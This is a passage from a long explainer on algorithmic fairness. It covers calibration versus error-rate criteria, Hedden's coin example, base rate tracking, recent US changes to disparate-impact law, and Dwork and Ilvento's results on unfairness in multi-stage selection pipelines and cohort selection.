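| False positive rate | 10 of 50, or 20% | 4 of 68, or 5.9% |
| False negative rate | 10 of 50, or 20% | 16 of 32, or 50% |
| Average score of positive people | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Average score of negative people | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The scores are calibrated in both groups, and a flag is equally reliable in both. But a member of group A who will not reoffend is more than three times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. The four wrongly flagged people in group B are 20% of those flagged in that group but only 5.9% of those who will not reoffend. Northpointe's kind of test uses the first percentage and ProPublica's uses the second, so the scores would pass Northpointe's test and fail ProPublica's.

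The system could equalise the error rates without changing the scores. It would flag about 68% of group A's high band, chosen by lottery, and everyone in group B's high band plus about 8% of its low band. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of 13.5% and a false negative rate of 46%. The theorem permits this because the bands are still calibrated and only the decisions have changed. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022), a researcher's blog post, warns against stating the impossibility result as if it ruled out this combination. However, 80% of flags would be correct in group A and 65% in group B, and some people with a score of 0.2 would be flagged while others with 0.8 would not.

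A designer who wants the scores themselves to be balanced has fewer options. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, found that calibration is compatible with only one error-rate constraint, and that meeting that constraint while staying calibrated is no better than randomising some of an existing model's predictions. The example is an extreme case because, without better information about group B, the only calibrated way to give positive people the same average score in both groups is to score everyone in group A at 0.5. The system would have to discard all its information about group A, without any benefit to group B.

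Someone therefore has to choose, and defenders of comparing error rates often appeal to equal care. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Babic and Johnson King hold that a fair decision-maker cares equally about each group, and they treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as prima facie evidence of unfairness. In the example, group A has 10 false positives and 10 false negatives, while group B has 4 false positives and 16 false negatives, so the system gives group B the benefit of the doubt more often. Lazar and Stone object to a model that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group if its makers could improve it without making its predictions for others unreasonably worse. They are asking for better data or more work, which no impossibility theorem rules out.

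### People who carry coins

Hedden thinks most of the criteria are not requirements of fairness. He describes a perfectly fair predictor and checks which criteria it violates. In his example, each person gets a random coin labeled with its chance of landing heads, then goes at random to room A or room B. The predictor ignores the rooms, reads each person's label as their score, and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

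Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads in exactly the proportions on their labels, each room has 10 heads and 10 tails, so the base rates are equal. But the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the false negative rates are 10% and 40%. The predictor is wrong about 4 people in room A and 8 in room B. It predicts heads for 12 people in room A and 10 in room B, which violates statistical parity. Of the eleven criteria Hedden tests, the predictor satisfies only calibration within groups.

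The error rates differ between the rooms because most coins in room A are far from 0.5, which makes them easy to call, while those in room B are close to it. The rates therefore reflect the mix of coins as well as how the predictor works. Hedden concludes that no criterion except perhaps calibration is necessary for fairness. He argues for calibration on the grounds that if one score meant different risks in different groups, using it would amount to treating people differently because of their group.

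His conclusion covers only predictions, not the decisions people base on them, and only unfairness to individuals on account of their group. He allows that calibration may not be enough for fairness, and that violating another criterion may still be evidence of unfairness. When a fair predictor has bad effects on a disadvantaged group, he would often rather leave the predictor alone and fix the effects by other means, such as different risk thresholds or changes in the tax code. He compares this to a city that keeps its congestion charge and cuts income tax for low earners, instead of complicating the charge with exemptions.

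The example shows that the criteria aren't necessary for fairness, since one fair case that breaks a criterion is enough to prove that. It is less useful as a guide to real groups. If 40 people are assigned at random to two rooms of 20, the chance of exactly this split is about 1 in 138 billion. Less lopsided splits would break the criteria too, but with thousands of people in each room, both rooms would have almost the same mix of coins and the gaps would nearly vanish. A large, lasting gap between real groups therefore means that group membership is connected to something the system reads or to how well the system reads it. The connection may be innocent, but an auditor has good reason to look for it.

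Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) make a different objection in *People are not coins*. A coin's label describes that particular coin, and one can establish it by tossing the coin many times. Nobody can release the same defendant that many times, so COMPAS-type scores are based on what other, similar defendants did. Viganò and colleagues compare two car insurers, one that prices a driver on her own record and one that prices her on the records of people her age. They argue that the second insurer's approach is wrong unless something justifies it, because it fails to treat her as an individual. Part of the justification might be that the harm of wrong predictions falls proportionately on different groups, which equalised odds could secure.

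This leaves room for error-rate criteria but doesn't establish any of them, and Viganò and colleagues don't claim to know which one would be right. Hedden also gives a version of the case that is harder to answer this way. He supposes a perfectly calibrated predictor of loan defaults or reoffending that can use any features, and again assigns people to rooms at random. Such a predictor could learn from other people's data and still violate the other criteria without treating anyone unfairly because of their room.

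Calibration also has critics. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that people don't think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased, and that algorithms shouldn't face a different standard. Hu objects that a score calibrated for one pair of groups will be miscalibrated for others unless it is perfectly accurate.

### Base rate tracking

Another philosopher, Benjamin Eva, has proposed a cohort test that closely resembles individual fairness. Base rate tracking requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, splits this into two halves. The first says that the scores may not differ by more than the base rates do:

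|average score of A − average score of B| ≤ |base rate of A − base rate of B|.

This has the same form as D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y), with groups in place of people. The gap in average scores measures the difference in treatment, and the gap in base rates replaces the similarity metric. Eva argues that the group version is easier to defend because two groups are alike with respect to defaulting to the extent that their default rates are close, whereas any metric for comparing two people that is learned from data relies on a second algorithm whose fairness is also in question.

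The second half requires the scores to differ by at least as much as the base rates do. The Lipschitz condition has no such requirement. Eva's example of a violation is a pretrial system that rates women about as likely to reoffend as men when they are much less likely to. The Stanford Encyclopedia expresses doubt that the principle holds everywhere, and offers airport screening as a counterexample.

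In the worked case, the average scores are 0.5 for group A and 0.32 for group B, the same as the base rates, so the scores pass. The flags fail because the cutoff exaggerates the difference between the groups. The system flags 50% of group A and 20% of group B, a gap of 30 points, while the base rates differ by only 18 points.

The same can happen with scores that are only weakly calibrated, meaning that a score corresponds to the same risk in each group but needn't equal that risk. If the system relabelled its bands 1 and 0, people with the same score would still be equally likely to be positive in both groups, but the groups' average scores would be 0.5 and 0.2. According to *Reevaluating COMPAS*, COMPAS satisfies weak calibration, which Eva thinks is not enough for fairness.

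Base rate tracking is strictly weaker than calibration but still conflicts with equalised odds in all but trivial cases, as Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) proved in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*. The calculation above shows why, because its last line needs only the gap in average scores to equal the gap in base rates, which is what base rate tracking requires.

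The test's main weakness is that swapping scores within a group leaves the average unchanged. Suppose the system gave group A's high-risk half a score of 0.2 and its low-risk half 0.8. The average would still be 0.5, so the system would pass base rate tracking, though it would fail calibration. Eva accepts this and would use several group criteria together. But in a large dataset, even that combination would probably miss a swap between just one strong and one weak applicant. Eva reasonably replies that such a swap wrongs the strong applicant but not her group, which concedes that someone still has to compare individuals.

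Base rates are also harder to obtain than Eva suggests, because lenders have no repayment records for the people they refused and arrests are an imperfect measure of crime.

### Disparate impact in American law

American employment law has long used a cruder group comparison. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination. Under the four-fifths rule in the federal *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. An employer that hires 30% of one group's applicants and 20% of another's has a ratio of 67%, which is below the threshold. The rule is a form of statistical parity with a tolerance, and an employer that fails it can still defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business.

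Federal agencies have been dismantling this approach since April 23, 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. According to NCLC (2026), a consumer law centre that opposes the change, the order directs agencies to eliminate disparate impact from guidance, regulation and enforcement. In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded the disparate-impact provisions in its rules under Title VI, which covers federally funded programmes, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The Education Department followed in July 2026, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported.

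On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a final lending rule that removed the "effects test" and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The test had been in the credit regulations since 1977. The change took effect on July 21, though Greenberg Traurig cautioned in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that courts might not agree with the bureau's reading.

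The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) proposed in January to remove its disparate-impact regulations and leave questions of disparate impact to the courts. NCSHA, an association of state housing agencies, notes that the Supreme Court had already confirmed in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act.

The most direct challenge to group comparisons in hiring came on June 9, 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that its interpretations of Title VII, including the Uniform Guidelines, rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law. Under the new reading, described in a Justice Department press release, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. The person suing must show that the specific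 practice directly caused the unequal outcomes and identify an alternative that is equally effective for the employer but produces fewer unequal outcomes. So an applicant who showed only that 30% of one group and 20% of another passed an aptitude test would lose.

The EEOC is also withdrawing the guidelines themselves. Its agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the agency had sent the proposal to the White House for review by October.

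But agencies can't repeal statutes, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring for it because liability will outlast the guidelines. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* notes that California, Massachusetts and New Jersey also have strict anti-discrimination rules. Group statistics matter even where only intentional discrimination is unlawful, since data can be part of the evidence of intent, as the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins points out.

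## Why fair selection and fair scoring can produce an unfair process

The tests described so far assess one rule at a time, but many decisions result from several rules applied in turn. A firm might screen CVs, hire a team from the applicants who pass and later promote one member, with different people running each step. Dwork and Ilvento argue that fairness has to be judged over the whole process. They showed that individually fair rules can combine into an unfair system, and that rules that look unfair can combine into a fair one. An auditor who tests each part separately therefore can't safely conclude whether the whole process is fair.

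When a system classifies the same people several times for the same task, unfairness builds up gradually and the harm is limited. The harm is much worse when a later step compares people with whoever is left after an earlier one.

### Two stages, each fair on its own

In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, Dwork and colleagues study the shortest process of this kind, a two-stage cohort pipeline. The first stage selects a cohort C, usually with some randomness. The second stage gives each member x a score s(C, x) between 0 and 1, such as a chance of promotion. The score may depend on who else is in the cohort. People who aren't selected get no score.

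Each stage has its own fairness condition. Write p(x) for the chance that the cohort includes x, and d(x, y) as before for the distance between two people under the similarity metric. Selection is individually fair if, for every two people,

|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

Scoring has intra-cohort individual fairness if, in every cohort C that the first stage might pick, every two members x and y satisfy

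|s(C, x) − s(C, y)| ≤ d(x, y).

The second condition compares only people in the same cohort, so it doesn't limit how much one person's score would change if she were in a different cohort.

Fair selection and fair scoring together do not guarantee a fair process. Suppose 20 people are divided into four fixed teams of five, and one team is drawn at random with equal chances. Every member of the drawn team scores 1 if it is team A and 0 if it is any other team. Selection is fair under any metric because everyone has a 1/4 chance of being drawn, and scoring is fair under any metric because members of the same team always get the same score. But if two people are identical under the metric and only one is on team A, that person has a 1/4 chance of scoring 1 and the other has no chance. If selected, their chances are 1 and 0.

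The proof works for any division into teams, so a company could put all its favourites on the team it means to reward. However, the gap in overall chances between two identical people can't exceed 0.5. They get equal scores whenever they are in the same cohort, so only cohorts that include one without the other can create a gap. Since they have equal chances of selection, at most half of all draws can include the first without the second. With two teams instead of four, the gap would be exactly 0.5. Conditional on selection, the gap can be as large as 1.

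This doesn't contradict the post-processing guarantee, which assumes that each later step depends only on a person's own outcome. In the example with four teams, that outcome is "selected" or "not selected". A second stage that used only this outcome would have to treat all selected people the same, whichever team they were on. The scoring rule breaks the assumption because it also depends on which team a person is on.

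Counting the team as part of the outcome does not save the guarantee, because the first stage is then no longer fair. The person on the favoured team has a 1/4 chance of the outcome "selected with the favoured team" and the other person has none, so their outcome probabilities differ by 1/4 although the distance between them is 0. The remedy, which is to give similar people similar chances of landing in each kind of cohort, comes roughly from this observation.

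The process can be unfair even without fixed teams or an extreme reward rule. In a 2020 talk, Dwork and colleagues described a company that hires two of four candidates, one rated 0.8, two rated 0.5 (A and B) and one rated 0.2. It hires A with the strongest candidate 50% of the time, B with the strongest 30% of the time, and B with the weakest 20% of the time. It then promotes the higher-rated of the pair with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. Both stages meet their fairness conditions, and A and B each have a 50% chance of being hired. But A is always hired with the strongest candidate, so A's overall chance of promotion is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. B is sometimes hired with the weakest, so B's chance is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 24%.

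### The same qualifications on two teams

Dwork and colleagues also compare two invented teams of five under several common personnel policies. The distance between two people is the difference in their qualifications. Apart from rounding, every percentage in the table meets the intra-cohort condition.

| | Qualification | Chance of promotion | Equal team bonus | Chance of a performance plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
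| **First team (average 0.6)** | | | | |
| Alice | 0.8 | 35% | 60 | 0% |
| Eve | 0.8 | 35% | 60 | 0% |
| Bob | 0.7 | 25% | 60 | 10% |
| Charlie | 0.5 | 5% | 60 | 30% |
| Dan | 0.2 | 0% | 60 | 60% |
| **Second team (average 0.4)** | | | | |
| Frank | 0.8 | 57% | 40 | 0% |
| George | 0.6 | 36% | 40 | 0% |
| Julia | 0.3 | 7% | 40 | 24% |
| Ivan | 0.2 | 0% | 40 | 33% |
| Harriet | 0.1 | 0% | 40 | 43% |

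Alice and Frank are equally qualified, but Frank is much more likely to be promoted. The company expects to promote one person per team and favours the best qualified as far as the intra-cohort condition allows. Let a be Alice's chance. Eve's must be the same. Bob is 0.1 below Alice, so his chance can be at most 0.1 lower, and Charlie's can be at most 0.3 lower. Dan is far enough behind to get 0. The chances add up to 1, so

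a + a + (a − 0.1) + (a − 0.3) = 1,

which gives a = 0.35. Frank has no equal on his team and only George anywhere near him. If his chance is b, the sum is b + (b − 0.2) + (b − 0.5) = 1, and b is about 0.567. (The exact figures for Frank, George and Julia are 56.7%, 36.7% and 6.7%.)

George also has a better chance than Bob, even though Bob is better qualified. The intra-cohort condition does not cause these gaps, and it narrows the one between Alice and Frank. If a company promoted the best person on each team and tossed a coin to break ties, Alice would have a 50% chance and Frank a 100% chance.

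The advantage reverses under equal team bonuses. The company sets each team's bonus in proportion to its average qualification and pays every member the same, so Alice gets 60 and Frank gets 40. The last column shows stack ranking, in which a company puts its weakest performers on performance plans or fires them. Dan and Ivan both have a qualification of 0.2, but Dan's chance of a plan is nearly twice Ivan's because Dan has fewer weak colleagues. If the company always picked the worst member of each team, Dan would certainly get a plan and Ivan would not. A strong team can therefore help or hurt someone's career, depending on the policy, which the people who form the teams may not know.

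Suppose the company needs only one of these teams and chooses each half the time. All ten people have a 50% chance of selection, so selection is fair under any metric. Alice's overall chance of promotion is 17.5% and Frank's is 28.5%. Under the equal-bonus policy, their expected bonuses are 30 and 20. An auditor who checked selection rates and compared teammates would miss these differences, because the selection rates are equal and every gap between teammates is within what the metric allows. Comparing the teams' average promotion rates wouldn't help, since each team promotes one in five.

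The company might reply that Alice and Frank aren't competing for the same thing. If promotion means leading one's own team, Frank is the obvious leader of his, while Alice's team has two equally good candidates. This is a good defence of the manager, who has to choose from the people on the team, but a weaker one of the company, which decided who would compete with whom. If team leaders are paid more, Alice has a lower chance of earning that pay because of the team the company put her on.

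### Packing, splitting and adversarial ranking

Differences like the one between Alice and Frank would matter less if they affected people at random. Dwork and colleagues describe three ways of forming teams that cause these differences to disadvantage a minority group. They assume that talent is distributed identically in the minority and the majority, so differences in ability can't explain the results.

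The first is packing. A company has had trouble keeping minority employees, so it puts its most promising minority hires on the same team to support each other. It puts each of its most promising majority hires on a different one of the other teams. The table shows what happens if Alice and Eve belong to the minority and Frank to the majority. The minority's best people compete with each other for one promotion, while Frank has little competition. Packing also hurts the minority hires when a team divides a fixed bonus pool by merit, and it can expose them to stack ranking.

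In splitting, the company does the opposite and makes each highly qualified minority hire the only highly qualified person on their team, so that they stand out. If Frank is now the minority employee and Alice and Eve belong to the majority, he does better at promotion time. But under equal team bonuses, his weaker colleagues lower his bonus to 40, while Alice and Eve get 60.

Splitting can happen without any policy on teams. Suppose a company is staffing an unglamorous project, such as maintaining old Fortran code. Talented majority candidates turn it down because they expect better offers, so the recruiters try harder to recruit talented minority candidates, who may be less confident of their other options. The minority hires end up as the only strong people on a weak team.

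An auditor might respond by checking that qualified people from both groups join teams of similar average quality. This would catch packing and splitting, but it misses adversarial ranking, in which the company pairs almost every minority member of a team with a slightly better majority member. Consider two of a company's teams:

- Team A has a majority member at 0.9, a minority member at 0.8 and a majority member at 0.1.
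- Team B has majority members at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5.

Both teams average 0.6. If the company promotes the best person on each team, the minority employee at 0.8 has no chance and the majority employee at 0.8 is certain to succeed. The intra-cohort condition narrows this gap considerably. Under the promotion rule used for the table, the minority employee's chance would be 45% and the majority employee's about 53%. The remaining gap doesn't show up in the team averages because a very weak colleague can offset a slightly stronger rival in the average, while only the rival affects who comes first. A team bonus that depends only on the average would be the same for both employees.

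A company can do all this and still select its teams fairly. In the full version of the paper, Dwork and colleagues proved that a company can start from almost any list of acceptable teams and find probabilities for drawing one of them that satisfy the selection condition. The list must include a set of teams that together contain each person in the population exactly once, and similar people must appear on similar numbers of teams. Neither requirement concerns who is on a team with whom. A college could use the method for a good purpose, such as admitting a class with a sensible mix of interests, but an employer could also use it to draw from a list of teams on which the best person is almost never from the minority.

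Proving bad intent would be hard, because packing and splitting both have respectable justifications. The examples use invented teams and scores, so they don't show how often any of this happens. They do show that an employer can't prove its process is fair by pointing to fair hiring and fair treatment within each team.

### Chances overall and chances given selection

Alice's chance of promotion was 17.5% before the company chose a team and 35% afterwards. Which figure we use can decide whether the process counts as fair for people with similar but unequal qualifications, but it doesn't matter for two equally qualified people, because any gap between their chances is too large.

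Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with two job candidates, also called Alice and Bob, who are at most 0.1 apart. The company hires each with the same probability, p, and never hires both. Its offer letter states the chance of promotion after a year. An *unconditional* test treats people who weren't hired as having a score of 0 and compares overall chances. It requires

p × |Alice's chance in the letter − Bob's chance in the letter| ≤ d(Alice, Bob).

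If p is 0.1 and the distance is 0.1, Alice's letter can guarantee promotion and Bob's can rule it out. Their overall chances of promotion are then 10% and 0%, a difference the metric allows. The intra-cohort condition never applies, because they are never on the same team. A *conditional* test, which compares their chances given selection, would find a gap of 1, ten times the distance.

The talk by Dwork and colleagues has a less extreme version. Two candidates rated 0.5 and 0.49 each have a 10% chance of a job. Their overall chances of promotion are 4% and 3%, so the gap of one percentage point is the most the metric permits. If they are hired, though, their chances of promotion are 40% and 30%.

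The right test depends on what people experience between the stages. If a firm screens CVs and interviews straight afterwards, applicants mostly care about getting an interview, and the unconditional test seems right. But a promotion or bonus may come years after hiring, when the employee has given up other offers and built a life around the job. It is then little comfort to her that the hiring lottery once reduced the difference between her and a colleague.

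The conditional test is also the stronger one, provided selection is fair. Write S(x) for x's average score once selected, so that x's overall average is p(x)S(x). Then

|p(x)S(x) − p(y)S(y)| ≤ p(x)|S(x) − S(y)| + S(y)|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ 2d(x, y).

A process that passes the conditional test can therefore exceed the unconditional limit by at most a factor of two. When selection is rare, passing the unconditional test gives no such guarantee about the conditional limit, as the offer letters show. But the conditional test is harder to satisfy and does not cover people who were never selected, so the condition on selection is still needed.

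### Equal averages and unequal certainty

Both tests can compare average scores, but averages can hide differences in how scores are distributed. In another example from Dwork and colleagues, Charlie and Danielle are equally qualified and equally likely to get an offer. Danielle's letter always gives her a 70% chance of promotion. Charlie has a 70% chance of getting a letter that guarantees promotion and a 30% chance of getting one that rules it out. Their average chances are equal at both stages, so the process passes both the conditional and unconditional tests.

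But Charlie learns his outcome when the letter arrives, while Danielle has to wait a year to learn hers. That matters because if Charlie's letter rules out promotion, he can turn the job down and look elsewhere, whereas Danielle has to decide without knowing. One of them may still end up luckier, but that is separate from how much each knows when choosing.

Ordinary team formation can produce the same pattern. In the talk by Dwork and colleagues, three candidates are rated 0.5, and the company hires each of them 40% of the time, always in a team of two. Two of them work only with each other, and each has a 50% chance of promotion once hired. The third works half the time with someone rated 1.0, when his chance is 30%, and half the time with someone rated 0.1, when it is 70%. All three have an overall promotion chance of 20%, but only the third can learn much about his prospects by finding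 out who his colleague is.

Detecting this requires comparing the whole distribution of each person's scores. Total variation distance, the measure used earlier for individual fairness, is too strict. If one person always scores 0.7 and another scores 0.69 or 0.71 with equal probability, they never have exactly the same score, so the total variation distance is 1, the maximum. Dwork and colleagues replace it with mass-moving distance. This is the smallest number v such that shifting each score by at most v/2 can bring the total variation distance down to v/2 or less. For these two people it is at most 0.02, because shifting the second person's scores by 0.01 makes them all 0.7.

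The mass-moving distance between Charlie's and Danielle's distributions is 0.6. Charlie's zeros are too far from Danielle's 0.7 for a small shift to match them, so 30% of the probability stays unmatched, and v must be twice that. The metric puts the two candidates at distance 0, so the offers fail the fairness condition.

Dwork and colleagues agree that treating the pipeline as one rule and testing only its final outcomes would catch much of the unfairness in these cases. But a test of final averages would pass both sets of offer letters. Treating the pipeline as one rule also gives the designer of any one stage little guidance and ties the company to a single pay policy, when companies often change pay as the market changes. A manager who sets bonuses may not even know that software screened the CVs. Dwork and colleagues would rather design the selection stage to stay fair under a range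 of later policies.

### When another task comes first

A process can also go wrong when nobody is compared with anyone else. Dwork and Ilvento consider two advertisers, one offering jobs and one selling household goods, that want the only advertising slot on a web page. Each decides at random whether to bid for a visitor. The household goods advertiser pays more, so it gets the slot whenever it bids.

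Suppose two visitors are equally suited to the job, and the job advertiser bids for each with probability 0.5. The household advertiser bids for the first with probability 0.8 and for the second with probability 0.2. This can be perfectly fair by the household advertiser's own metric if the two visitors differ enough in what they are likely to buy. The job advertisement appears only if the household advertiser doesn't bid and the job advertiser does:

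- For the first visitor, the chance is (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.1.
- For the second visitor, it is (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.4.

The job advertiser treated two equally suitable people identically, but one now has four times the other's chance of access to the job because their shopping habits differ.

Giving priority to the other advertiser, or breaking ties by lottery, doesn't remove the problem in general. Dwork and Ilvento proved that for any two tasks and any tie-breaking rule, there are individually fair classifiers that produce unfair results when they compete. The only requirement is that each task's metric assigns at least one pair of people a distance strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem proves only that such classifiers exist, but they can be ordinary. If the first task has strict priority, the results are unfair whenever two people are equal for the second task, the first classifier selects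 them with different probabilities, and the second has a nonzero chance of selecting them.

Dwork and Ilvento cite some evidence from real advertising. In a study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, ads for science and technology careers were meant to be gender-neutral but reached men and women unevenly because other advertisers were competing hard for certain people's attention. Work by Amit Datta and colleagues also found gender differences in advertising but didn't settle whether competition or discrimination caused them.

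In the same example, a rule that looks unfair could make the system fair. If the job advertiser always bid for the first visitor but bid for the second only a quarter of the time, their chances would be equal, at 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. An auditor who saw only the bids would accuse the advertiser of favouring the first visitor. But the advertiser would need to know its rival's behaviour to bid this way. Dwork and Ilvento also offer a method that doesn't require this knowledge: choose one advertiser at random before either considers the visitor. This method leaves the space empty more often.

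Correcting for competition group by group can leave a subgroup excluded. Suppose a job advertisement reaches 50 of 100 qualified men. Of 100 equally qualified women, 30 are new mothers, and a household advertiser outbids everyone for all 30. The job advertisement reaches 35 of the other 70 women. The job advertiser notices that it is reaching only 35% of women and raises its bids for women until it reaches 50 of those 70. It now reaches 50% of both men and women, but no new mothers. Testing mothers separately would reveal the problem, but the job advertiser probably doesn't know who they are, and the law may forbid it to ask. Dwork and Ilvento add that missing job advertisements over a long period could help stall mothers' careers.

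Sometimes the person has to choose between the two tasks. A school might offer free breakfast and an exam preparation class at the same hour. Both offers can be fair, but a hungry student will probably choose breakfast over the class, while an equally able student who ate at home will not. The remedy here is a breakfast that students can take to class.

### Getting in somewhere

Dwork and Ilvento show how colleges that each admit students fairly can together form an unfair system for school leavers who need a place at any one of them. Two equally qualified students can have different chances of a place because one can afford more application fees. If every college would independently admit each of them with probability 0.3, a student who applies to two colleges has a 51% chance of at least one place, and a student who applies to four has a 76% chance.

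Even when two students apply to the same colleges, their overall chances of admission can differ by more than the metric allows. Suppose the metric puts them 0.4 apart, and each college admits one with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.1. Each college is fair, because its gap is no larger than 0.4. But if both students apply to two colleges, their chances of getting into at least one are 75% and 19%, a gap of 0.56. The gap stays above 0.4 for up to eight colleges and then falls below it, because both students become increasingly likely to get in somewhere. Students apply to perhaps five or ten colleges, so for most of them the gap would be too large. The problem disappears if every student has at least an even chance at every college, because adding another fair college then keeps the system fair.

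A university place is also of little use to a student who can't pay for it. Dwork and Ilvento imagine a university that admits ten students with identical academic records. Two have private funding, five need a quarter of their tuition paid and three need all of it paid. The aid office has limited money, so it holds a lottery that gives each of the ten the same chance of full aid. Each office has treated all ten alike, but the two with private funding can attend whatever the lottery decides, while the other eight can attend only if they win. Judged by academic record, the result is unfair because the students' records are identical but their chances of attending differ. The money would go further if the aid office gave each of the eight only what they needed, but it would then no longer be treating all ten alike.

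## Selecting a cohort so that later scoring stays fair

A company that hires a team today may not know how it will pay or promote people in two years, and rules for those future decisions are hard to enforce. Dwork and colleagues therefore design the selection stage so that later scoring stays fair. The company first needs a fair way to fill a fixed number of places, which is itself difficult.

### Filling a fixed number of places

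Dwork and Ilvento call this the cohort selection problem. The task is to choose exactly n people from a population so that no two people's chances of being chosen differ by more than the distance between them.

Always selecting the n best candidates can give similar candidates very different chances. Suppose a company has two places and three candidates rated 1, 0.51 and 0.5, and the distance between two people is the difference in their ratings. If the company takes the top two, the second candidate has a chance of 1 and the third has a chance of 0, although the metric allows their chances to differ by at most 0.01. The company could instead toss a separate coin for each candidate, weighted by rating. That respects the metric, but it fills exactly two places only half the time. A lottery that gives every candidate the same chance would respect the metric and fill both places, but it would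 ignore the ratings.

Dwork and Ilvento offer two methods that start from a classifier that is fair when it assesses people one at a time. PermuteThenClassify works as follows:

1. Put everyone in a random order.
2. Run the classifier on each person in turn and accept those it approves.
3. Stop once n people are in. If the number of people left ever equals the number of places left, accept all of them.

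The proof pairs each order with an equally likely one in which x and y have swapped positions and everyone else stays put. The gap between x's chance of being selected in one order and y's chance in the other is never larger than the gap between their chances of being approved by the classifier. The method's weakness is its last step. If the classifier approves about 5 people in a pool of 1,000 and the company needs 50, about 45 places go to whoever is at the end of the list.

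WeightedSampling gives every cohort of n people a weight equal to the sum of its members' chances under the classifier, then draws one cohort with probability proportional to its weight. It is fair if the classifier's chances add up to at least 1 across the population. Otherwise, a small advantage can become much larger. For example, if one candidate has a chance of 0.01 and everyone else has 0, that candidate is certain to be selected because every cohort with nonzero weight includes them.

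Dwork and Ilvento note that listing every possible cohort takes a lot of computation. For example, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 people from 100. A two-step draw gives each cohort the same probability as WeightedSampling without the list: choose one person with probability proportional to her chance under the classifier, then fill the other n − 1 places at random from everyone else. Because the classifier influences only one of the n places, WeightedSampling is close to a plain lottery.

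### Candidates who arrive one at a time

Both methods require knowing how many candidates there are. An employer that must answer each candidate before seeing the next can still run PermuteThenClassify if it knows the number and candidates arrive in random order. They usually don't arrive in random order, because friends of current employees hear about a job first. If the employer knows only the number, it can draw n positions in the queue at random beforehand and hire whoever turns up in them, which is fair but selects candidates no better than a lottery would.

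If the number of applicants is unknown and their arrival order may favour some people, no method works. The employer must fill n places. If only n people apply, it has to accept them all, and when the nth arrives it can't tell whether another will follow, so it must always accept the first n. Someone who always arrives after them has no chance, while they are certain of a place. This breaks the fairness condition unless the metric puts that person at the maximum distance of 1 from each of them. Dwork and Ilvento considered letting the employer occasionally miss its target when few people apply, but found that this doesn't work either.

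### One slot and several tasks

Dwork and Ilvento's remedy for competing advertisers, RandomizeThenClassify, works for any set of tasks that compete for the same person. The website picks one task at random, using the same odds for every visitor, and runs only that task's classifier. If it picks a task with probability q, each visitor's chance of seeing that advertisement is q times what it would have been without competition. The gap between any two visitors' chances shrinks by the same factor, so it stays within the metric's limit.

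In the earlier case of the job and household goods advertisers, a coin toss between the two gives both visitors a 25% chance of seeing the job advertisement. But the website shows nothing to the first visitor 35% of the time, up from 10%, and nothing to the second 65% of the time, up from 40%. The website can run the method without the advertisers' cooperation.

Having the website draw the task first would also block a trick that Dwork and Ilvento describe. An employer that wants mostly men for a technical job could bid aggressively to show women an advertisement for a team management job with a single opening, so that they rarely see the technical one. Once the task is drawn, bidding more for one advertisement can't crowd out the other.

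### Robustness and the policy

A fair cohort selection method controls who gets in but not who else is in their cohort, which is why the equally qualified Alice and Frank fared differently at promotion time. Dwork and colleagues call a selection rule *robust* to a family of scoring rules if the whole process of selection and scoring is individually fair under every rule in the family.

The family of later scoring rules can't include every rule that treats teammates fairly. Suppose three identical candidates, a, b and c, are competing for two places. The later rule gives both members 0 if the team is a and b, 1 if it is a and c, and 0.5 if it is b and c. Fair selection has to give the three candidates equal chances, so it has to pick each team a third of the time. Under any fair selection rule, the identical candidates therefore have different average scores when selected, with a averaging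 0.5, b 0.25 and c 0.75.

So the company has to commit itself to some limits, which Dwork and colleagues call a policy. A policy doesn't list the permitted scoring rules. It bounds the difference between one person's score in one cohort and another person's score in another:

δ((C, x), (C′, y)) = the largest value of |s(C, x) − s(C′, y)| under any permitted scoring rule s.

If every permitted rule ignores teammates, as a pay scale based only on qualifications would, this bound can be as low as d(x, y) for all cohorts, and any fair selection rule is robust. If there is no limit on how differently the rules may treat different teams, δ can be 1 even for two identical people. The designer of the selection stage doesn't need the exact figures because an overestimate is safe, although it makes the selection rule harder to design.

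### The main theorem

A placement is a particular person in a particular cohort. For each pair of people x and y, the designer sorts all their possible placements into clusters so that no permitted rule can score two placements in the same cluster very differently. If x and y are similar, they should have similar chances of being in each cluster.

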